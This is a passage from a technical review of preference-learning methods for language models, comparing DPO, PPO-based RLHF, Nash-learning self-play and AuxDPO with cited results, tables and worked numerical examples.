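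Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, tested whether dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption raises PPO's win rate over the starting model. Using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two data sets relabelled by a judge model, they ran PPO with preferences from a Bradley-Terry reward model, from a pairwise preference model, and from the judge itself, which also did the final evaluation. For each source they tried three ways of turning preferences into rewards and four strengths of the KL penalty. The table gives the win rate across those twelve settings.

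| Source of preferences | Helpful and harmless data: average (best) | OpenAssistant data: average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 55.9% (70.5%) | 59.3% (66.7%) |
| Pairwise preference model | 57.8% (69.9%) | 58.2% (65.1%) |
| The judge itself | 51.7% (68.4%) | 55.6% (66.7%) |

Neither alternative reliably beats the Bradley-Terry reward model. The judge has no misspecification, because it defines what counts as winning, yet it has the lowest average on both data sets. On the helpful and harmless data, the pairwise model predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the reward model (85% against 81%), but its best policy was no better than the reward model's.

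How far PPO reduced its own training loss did predict the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that difficulties in optimisation matter more than the choice of target. This may not hold for larger models or better-tuned PPO, and if the judge's preferences were close to Bradley-Terry, there was little to gain from removing the assumption. But the experiment tested the assumption directly within PPO, and removing it did not help.

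### Learning by playing against oneself

A policy trained against a fixed opponent may still lose to others. The natural remedy is to find a policy that no opponent can beat. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work assumes a score-based model of preferences because it simplifies the derivations, and this game-theoretic approach developed as a way to avoid that assumption.

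Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Because the game treats the players alike, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy. It is often a mixture of several responses.

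In the 80% cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. A, B and C each win 50% of the time against that mixture. Against any other mixture, at least one of them wins more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures serve a diverse population better. In their example, three types of people have preferences that combine into a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third, while maximising a Bradley-Terry reward leads to a single response. The contrast is much smaller with a KL penalty. If the rarer type makes up 30.3% of people and the other two 34.8% each, the reward gap between the best and worst response is 0.06. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF then gives the three responses probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%.

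### One algorithm, step by step

*Iterative Nash policy optimisation* (INPO) is one of the simpler ways to play this game with a language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add a KL penalty for each player, so the first player maximises and the second minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1,\,y'\sim\pi_2}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]+\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

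In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes pairs of responses, and a person or a model says which response in each pair is better. Training then minimises the average of

$$\Big(h_t-\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big)^2,\qquad h_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\frac{\beta}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\eta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}.$$

The result becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, and the next round begins. A larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. If $\eta=\beta$, the current policy drops out of the formula and the loss is the same as IPO's.

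With enough labels and a flexible enough network, each round produces

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\beta/\eta}\;e^{P(y\succ\pi_t)/\eta},$$

where $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the response's win rate against the current policy. The algorithm never has to measure this win rate. Averaged over the labels for a pair, the loss pulls $h_t$ towards $(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12)/\eta$. In a cycle, no policy can meet these targets for all three pairs, because they add up to more than zero around the circle and log-ratios cannot. The least-squares compromise gives each response a score equal to its average win rate, provided that the pairs are independent draws from $\pi_t$.

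So within a round, INPO also gives each response a single score. It can handle cyclic preferences because the score measures performance against the latest policy, and INPO recomputes it in the next round.

Suppose the reference policy answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$. Against this policy, A wins 56% of the time, B 35% and C 59%. After one round the probabilities are 66%, 22% and 12%. A gains because it beats B, which is still fairly common. By the third round they are 68%, 14% and 19%, and C wins about two thirds of its comparisons because the policy mostly answers A. After six rounds A is down to 57% and C up to 31%. The policy settles at 51% for A, 19% for B and 30% for C.

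| Policy for the 80% cycle | A | B | C | Win rate of the best challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 59% |
| DPO, with equal numbers of comparisons | 60% | 30% | 10% | 59% |
| Equilibrium with $\beta=0.1$ | 51% | 19% | 30% | 59% |
| Equilibrium with $\beta=0.01$ | 35% | 31% | 34% | 51% |
| Equilibrium with no KL penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantee of winning at least half the time holds only when the KL penalty is negligible. Win rates differ by less than 1, so $\beta=0.1$ is a heavy penalty in this game. At that setting, the equilibrium is no harder to beat than the reference policy.

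The equilibrium also does not depend on how often annotators compared each pair, provided there are enough labels to estimate every preference. When comparisons of C with A were a tenth as common as the others, the DPO policy chose A almost every time, with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy. The game's equilibrium would still give A, B and C a probability of one third each. If those comparisons are missing, a preference model has to extrapolate from the other pairs, just as a reward model does.

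### Self-play with PPO, and its costs

Swamy and colleagues show how to play the game with an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as PPO. In *self-play preference optimisation* (SPO), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares every pair, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They prove that a single policy playing against itself is enough, because the two players' positions are identical. They tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. When the preferences were cyclic, PPO-style training on a reward model always settled on a single choice, while SPO found the equilibrium mixture.

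This method compares every pair of responses, which means 28 comparisons for eight responses and 2,016 for a GRPO group of 64, whereas a reward model would score each response once. Zhang and colleagues instead use a knockout tournament, which finds the best and worst of eight responses in eleven comparisons, and train only on those two. But their proof requires independent draws from the policy, and the best and worst responses are not independent draws, so the algorithm in their experiments only loosely matches the one in their theorem.

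Plain self-play also has a convergence problem. The average of all the successive policies approaches the equilibrium, but the current policy keeps circling it, and using the average would mean storing every version of a large language model. A KL penalty can stop the circling, but it changes the equilibrium. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, and prove that this leads to the equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty.

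Wang and colleagues also tested training without self-play. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to be safer and measured the harm in its answers with a separate cost model, where lower is better. On one set of prompts, the SFT model scored 6.4. Three rounds of self-play lowered this to −11.4, while training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.2. They conclude that a policy trained on general preferences can overfit to its opponent, much as standard RLHF overfits to a reward model. However, some of the gain may have come from a looser KL penalty, since each new round also resets the reference policy, and keeping it fixed made results worse. General ability improved only slightly, with four rounds raising an 8-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

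The best-known positive result for this family comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. Their experiment is useful because it varies the algorithm separately from the source of the labels, which was either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed model.

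| Algorithm | Labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for general preferences, and pairwise labels do help in every comparison. But switching from DPO to INPO while keeping Bradley-Terry labels adds 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which is most of the total improvement. Since a reward model's labels contain no cycles for INPO to handle, INPO's squared loss or its anchor to the previous policy is a likelier explanation for this gain. The pairwise model may also be a better judge because it can read the two answers side by side.

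### How much welfare can each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much a method can lose when people each follow the Bradley-Terry model but have different tastes. Each user $i$ in their model gets a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from each response, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$. The number $s$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (The paper writes it $\beta$, which is easily confused with the weight of the KL penalty.)

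A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. It is measured for the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the learned policy achieves half the average utility it could have. The results assume unlimited data, and treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent because the policy can be any distribution within a limit on KL divergence.

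| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $s$ for large $s$, at most $D^2$ | grows at least exponentially in $s$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |

Here

$$D=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 1.08 for $s=1$, 2.53 for $s=5$ and about 5 for $s=10$.

The last row means that some loss is unavoidable. With $s=5$, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A's average utility is 0.20, and every other response's is 0.08. When A is compared with another response, the minority almost always chooses A and the majority chooses the other response 62% of the time. Every pair therefore splits 50–50 overall, so comparisons can't show that A's average utility is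 2.5 times as high.

Nash learning achieves the best possible bound because its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$,

$$\sigma\big(s(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\; s\Big(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(s)-\tfrac12}{s}.$$

When we average this over users and responses, taking $u$ from the Nash policy and $v$ from the best policy, the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $D = 1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's.

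The exponential loss for RLHF and DPO comes from a mismatch between the training data and the reference policy. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, response C appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never generates it. Most users like C best, get a little value from A and none from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. A and B both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and because the KL limit keeps C rare, the policy answers B almost every time. About 73% of users would have preferred A to B, but the data contains too few comparisons between the two to affect the fit. Nash learning uses the preference between A and B directly.

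If the pairs are not independent draws, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed $s$. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can also occur when the training responses come from the reference policy itself, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO.

These are worst cases, and measured losses are far smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. It compared the welfare of six overlapping groups, including coffee experts and people with children, with what each group would get from the best single policy for that group. In the worst-off group, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for the untrained reference policy, which serves all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised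 average welfare across the population but lowered it in several groups.

A version that serves different groups differently reduced the figure to 1.08. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, Nash learning did beat the untrained policy, at 1.36 against 1.74. Brodkey and colleagues tested neither RLHF nor DPO, so their results can't show whether the advantage in the worst-case bounds appears in practice.

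### Two separate choices

Whether a method uses the Bradley-Terry model and whether it trains on fresh responses are independent choices, and methods exist for all four combinations.

| | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Bradley-Terry model | DPO | online DPO, PPO with a standard reward model |
| Does not use it | IPO | INPO, SPO, PPO with a program's verdict |

A developer who switches from DPO to standard PPO moves from left to right in the table but still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Switching to IPO instead removes the assumption without generating any new responses. Wei and colleagues extend IPO, also offline, to problems where one set of comparisons records which answer is better and another records which is more harmful.

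## Do DPO and PPO agree when the Bradley-Terry model is right?

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming that labels are unlimited, both methods fully optimise their objectives, the reward model can represent the true rewards, and the policy can represent the optimal policy. The reward model then recovers the true rewards, so RLHF's second stage maximises the shared objective with the right reward. DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy, as its derivation shows. The proof does not require this policy to rank the preferred responses first, a condition that Yang and colleagues consider essential.

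Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reach a similar result without assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that the policy can express as implicit rewards, the two methods learn the same rewards from the same labels, however few, because they use the same loss. They therefore end up with the same policy.

Both results assume a perfect optimiser, which PPO only approximates, and both depend on what the networks can represent.

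### A policy that cannot fit the rewards

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how badly DPO can do when the policy is too limited. Wills and colleagues call this problem complementary to that of preferences that fit no set of scores, because a more flexible policy would help here.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{t}$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference policy has $t=0$, so each response starts with probability one third, and the mean reward is 2.00.

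With $\beta=1$, the first response's implicit reward is $t$ above the third's, and the second's is $t$ below the third's. Their true rewards are 1 and 2 above the third's, respectively. Matching the first gap requires $t=1$ and matching the second requires $t=-2$, so the policy can't match both. DPO compromises according to how many comparisons each pair has. In the example, almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, so DPO sets $t$ close to 1.

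| Method and data, $\beta=1$ | $t$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly second against third | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
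| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.0 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the second row, DPO favours the second-best response, cuts the probability of the best one from 33% to 9%, and lowers the mean reward. This happens even though the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO reaches the minimum of its loss, and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often. The fit is imperfect only because the policy has a single parameter.

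A reward model with three free scores would recover 2, 3 and 1 from the same data, because when labels are unlimited, even rare pairs have enough of them. But a reward model limited to scores of the form $c$, $-c$ and 0 would make the same error as DPO. RLHF does better here because its reward model is more flexible than its policy.

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every response to every prompt. The implicit rewards that a policy with $d$ parameters can express form a surface with at most $d$ dimensions. DPO finds the point on that surface that best fits the true preferences, again weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. If the true rewards are on the surface, DPO finds them whatever the weights. Otherwise, the solution depends on the weights. In the example, the surface is a line, and moving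 comparisons from one pair to another can shift the solution anywhere from $t=1$ to $t=-2$.

### The AuxDPO repair

The number of comparisons has no such effect on RLHF once the reward model is accurate. For large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference policy, Gopalan and colleagues show that the best parameters are approximately

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

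Here $\theta_0$ denotes the reference policy's parameters, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $F^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. In the example this gives $t\approx-1/(2\beta)$, while DPO on the lopsided data gives $t\approx 1/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ therefore shrinks DPO's error, but $t$ still has the wrong sign.

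The formula also shows that many different reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. Adding a quantity $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward changes nothing if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

In the example, this holds whenever $\delta$ is the same for the first two responses.

AuxDPO, proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, adds such a $\delta$ to each implicit reward in the DPO loss and learns it together with the policy. For the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the policy accounts for −0.5, 0.5 and 0 with $t=-0.5$, and $\delta$ supplies the remaining 2.5, 2.5 and 1. This fits every pair exactly, so the result no longer depends on which pairs annotators compared most. At $\beta=1$ the mean reward is 2.20, still below RLHF's 2.42, because the method relies on the large-$\beta$ approximation.

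In practice, AuxDPO learns two extra numbers for each preference pair and adds a penalty for violating the condition on $\delta$. This is hard to reconcile with the theory for a large model, which usually has far more parameters than there are training responses. The responses' gradients are then normally linearly independent, so only $\delta = 0$ meets the condition exactly on the training data. Gopalan and colleagues have to keep $\delta$ away from zero artificially, for example by normalising it.

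The test results are nevertheless good. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on either UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, or part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The tests measured how often it then answered held-out MMLU-Pro questions correctly. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
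|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how often three models gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. Its advantage was clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts, but it also remained when they trained every parameter. They did not run PPO or any other form of RLHF, so it is unclear whether AuxDPO gets close to the RLHF solution or helps for some other reason.

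### Four combinations of capacity

Shi and colleagues ask what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They still assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and they judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| adequate | adequate | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| adequate | too limited | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
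| too limited | adequate | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| too limited | too limited | equal if both have the same limits, otherwise either can win |

Their example of a limited policy uses the same one-parameter family as Gopalan and colleagues, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Raising $t$ makes the first response more likely relative to the third and the second less likely by the same factor. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, these effects cancel and DPO leaves the policy at $t=0$. With $\beta=0.1$, its score is 0.67. RLHF uses the true rewards, so it can learn to produce the same good response almost every time, for a score of 0.89. An unrestricted policy would split its probability between the two good responses and score 0.96.

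Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. If the third response's score must be the average of the other two, the best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise and stays at 0.67, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, reaches 0.96.

Training on fresh responses doesn't necessarily help a limited policy. In a numerical example, Shi and colleagues find that online DPO reaches the same poor solution as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF. But they also find a case where the policy and reward networks have the same limits and online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO, because it fits the rewards best on the responses that the current policy produces.

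When the reward model and the policy are both inadequate but one is more flexible, the extra flexibility doesn't always help. In one example, RLHF does worse when the reward model can choose a better-fitting reward function. The new function ranks the responses correctly but makes the reward gap between them twice its true size, so the restricted policy moves too far.

They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on prompts about safety. An existing harmlessness model supplied the "true" reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. With both limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. When neither was limited,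 RLHF came to outperform online DPO as they increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's updates approximate RLHF's less accurately when reward gaps are large.

These experiments are useful because both methods train on fresh responses, which removes one of the usual differences between them. But the experiments cover one small, old model with three random seeds, and freezing half a network is a much cruder limit than developers normally impose.

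Shi and colleagues argue that a limited policy is the more common problem in language models. A reward model only has to judge a finished response. A policy has to choose the first token well, which depends on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to write them. For each token, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescales, where $q^*$ is the reward itself at the last token and

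$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta}\Big]$$

at every earlier one, with $s$ the next token. Even a simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

### Learning from limited data

Learning a complicated target may also require more labels. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens, and only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. Reward-model training can use this sparsity by favouring solutions with few non-zero weights. The optimal policy's choice of first token also depends on which second token is likely to follow, so it can depend on all $d$ features.

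With $n$ preference pairs and $d$ features, $k$ of them relevant, the reward model's mean squared error in predicting reward gaps is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, ignoring minor factors. The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$. For 1,000 pairs and 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, these expressions equal about 0.26 and 1.

This advantage depends on narrow assumptions. Rewards are linear in known features, the researchers fix the second token's weights at their correct values, and the reward model is trained to find sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training does not do explicitly. Shi and colleagues note that the difference disappears if the policy instead uses the reward model's features to assign probabilities to whole responses.

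The bounds also establish the reward model's advantage only when data are scarce. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, and in the example above it drops below the reward model's at about 14,500 pairs. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer shows that the reward model is better.

Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on GPT-2 Large, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs labelled for overall quality or for safety. In both tasks, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit one as the data shrank. This fits the theory but doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

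Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, ask how the error depends on the number of dimensions in the reward model, $d_R$, and in the policy, $d_P$. They assume that rewards are linear in a set of features and that the policy's log-probabilities are too, apart from normalisation. Leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty itself, the expected reward that each method loses is of order

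$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

A small $\beta$ increases DPO's estimation error, while a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the reference policy. The best compromise is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO an error of the same order. If the policy has 100 times as many dimensions as the reward model, DPO's error is about 10 times as large as PPO's.

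For a fixed $\beta$, Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot, even when $d_R=d_P$. That conclusion is doubtful if the two methods also use the same features. Both methods then fit the same rewards and, for the same $\beta$, return the same policy, so the bounds must differ because of how the researchers derived them. The comparison is more informative when $d_R$ and $d_P$ differ.

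They also consider true rewards that the reward model cannot represent. RLHF then has an extra error that more data won't remove, while DPO can reduce its own extra error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow, if its policy can represent the optimum. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' case of a limited reward model. All these results rely on counting dimensions in linear models. There is no obvious equivalent for a neural network, whose number of parameters is a poor guide to how many labels it needs.

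### Is judging easier than writing?

Reward models and policies usually start from the same network, so it is not obvious why one should be easier to learn than the other. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels, and that scoring fresh responses with it adds none. By their equivalence result, training a reward model first should bring no benefit.

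In their experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs used for offline DPO, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same loss and settings, and neither used PPO. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

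They tested several explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. The gain persisted when all the training summaries came from one model, so the ability to learn from more varied data can't be the only reason reward models did better. The explicit reward models also predicted held-out labels on familiar data more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't fully explain the gain.

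Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*: recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore learns a simple rule for judging summaries, and the second stage of RLHF only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if DPO could restrict itself to that smaller set, it would find the same policy as RLHF, assuming the set contains the solutions to both. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

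Three further results support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The other two results come from tasks designed to make writing a summary hardly more complicated than judging one. The first limited summaries to two words, and online DPO gained only about 1 percentage point. The second rewarded summaries for sharing words, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge would have to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online DPO gained nothing on this task, although there was still room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

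However, other explanations would also predict these two results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed data set covers them better and fresh samples add less. In the word-matching task, the reward model may have been poor because it had to infer the content of reference summaries that were not in its input, and a poor reward model would not help whichever explanation is right.

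The hypothesis also predicts that the gap between online and offline training will close once there are enough labels to determine the best policy directly. The gap did not visibly narrow as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that the data set was probably far too small, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that judging isn't always easy to learn. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to evaluate its own answers. Using the trained model as the reward model improved the policy no more than prompting the original model to judge, and the paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the model it judges. This doesn't contradict the summarisation results, because the judge is a language model rather than a network trained to output a single score. But it suggests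 that those results may not carry over to tasks where checking an answer takes nearly as much skill as producing it.

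## What happens to responses the preference data do not cover?

A preference data set holds only a handful of the many responses the policy could write to each prompt. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each stored pair. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 1% and the other from 5% to 0.05%, the ratio rises from 2 to 20 and the loss falls, but about 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody judged.

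This can happen even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, as in the earlier example, where labels on A and B alone did not determine C's probability. The responses are out-of-distribution because they are unlike those in the preference data, though the prompts may be familiar.

### A counterexample with three responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a theorem that every policy PPO can find, using a reward model trained on the same pairs, also minimises the DPO loss. The theorem adds that the DPO loss has other minima that PPO cannot reach. The first part follows from DPO's derivation, since a reward model and its optimal policy have the same loss. For the second part, the paper gives an example in which the data contain a single preference pair.

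| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the first two responses, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. It is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so giving the first response a probability of 10% produces the same loss as giving it 100%. The RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero, so PPO never produces it.

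The difference between the methods depends entirely on that zero probability, and language models normally give every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy generates the third response once in a million times and $\beta=0.1$. RLHF then also gives the first response 10% and the third 90% if the reward model scores the third about 1.5 points above the first. Such a reward model fits the data perfectly, because the single label doesn't limit the third response's score. If all reference probabilities are positive and the reward model can output any score, both methods permit the same policies.

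Uncovered responses can gain probability even when the preference labels are not certain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) consider three responses, with two contradictory labels comparing the first two and no label covering the third. The DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that makes the first two responses equally likely, including one that gives them 5% each and the third 90%.

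Training also does not necessarily end at a given minimum of the loss. Suppose each response had its own adjustable score, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent on Xu and colleagues' pair would raise the first response's score, lower the second's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. If the starting policy almost never wrote the third response, training would end with nearly all the probability on the first, as it does with PPO.

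A real network computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Xu and colleagues tested a small network with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 11% to 23%. The explicit reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

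Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO leaves a good response's probability unchanged if the response is missing from the data. This can't be literally true of a network with shared parameters, but the loss contains no term that would raise an unseen response's probability because the response is good.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, even the preferred responses often become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. The paper describes it as benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

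DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even when it trains on one prompt with single-token responses. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but most of that probability moved to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and sharply raised that of "Yes". The 3% and 1% figures are the lowest points during training, averaged over separate runs on ten prompts. IPO, which does not use the Bradley-Terry model, gave similar results.

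A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the network's hidden state and the token's unembedding vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder may point in an unhelpful direction.

In a simplified version with one number per token, "Never" is at −1.2, "No" is at −1 and "Yes" is at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the hidden state, which also favours "Yes". Raising it by 5 changes the scores of the three tokens by −6, −5 and +5. "No" therefore gains 1 point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 11.

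For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each response, giving $H^+$ for the preferred one and $H^-$ for the other, and compute

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

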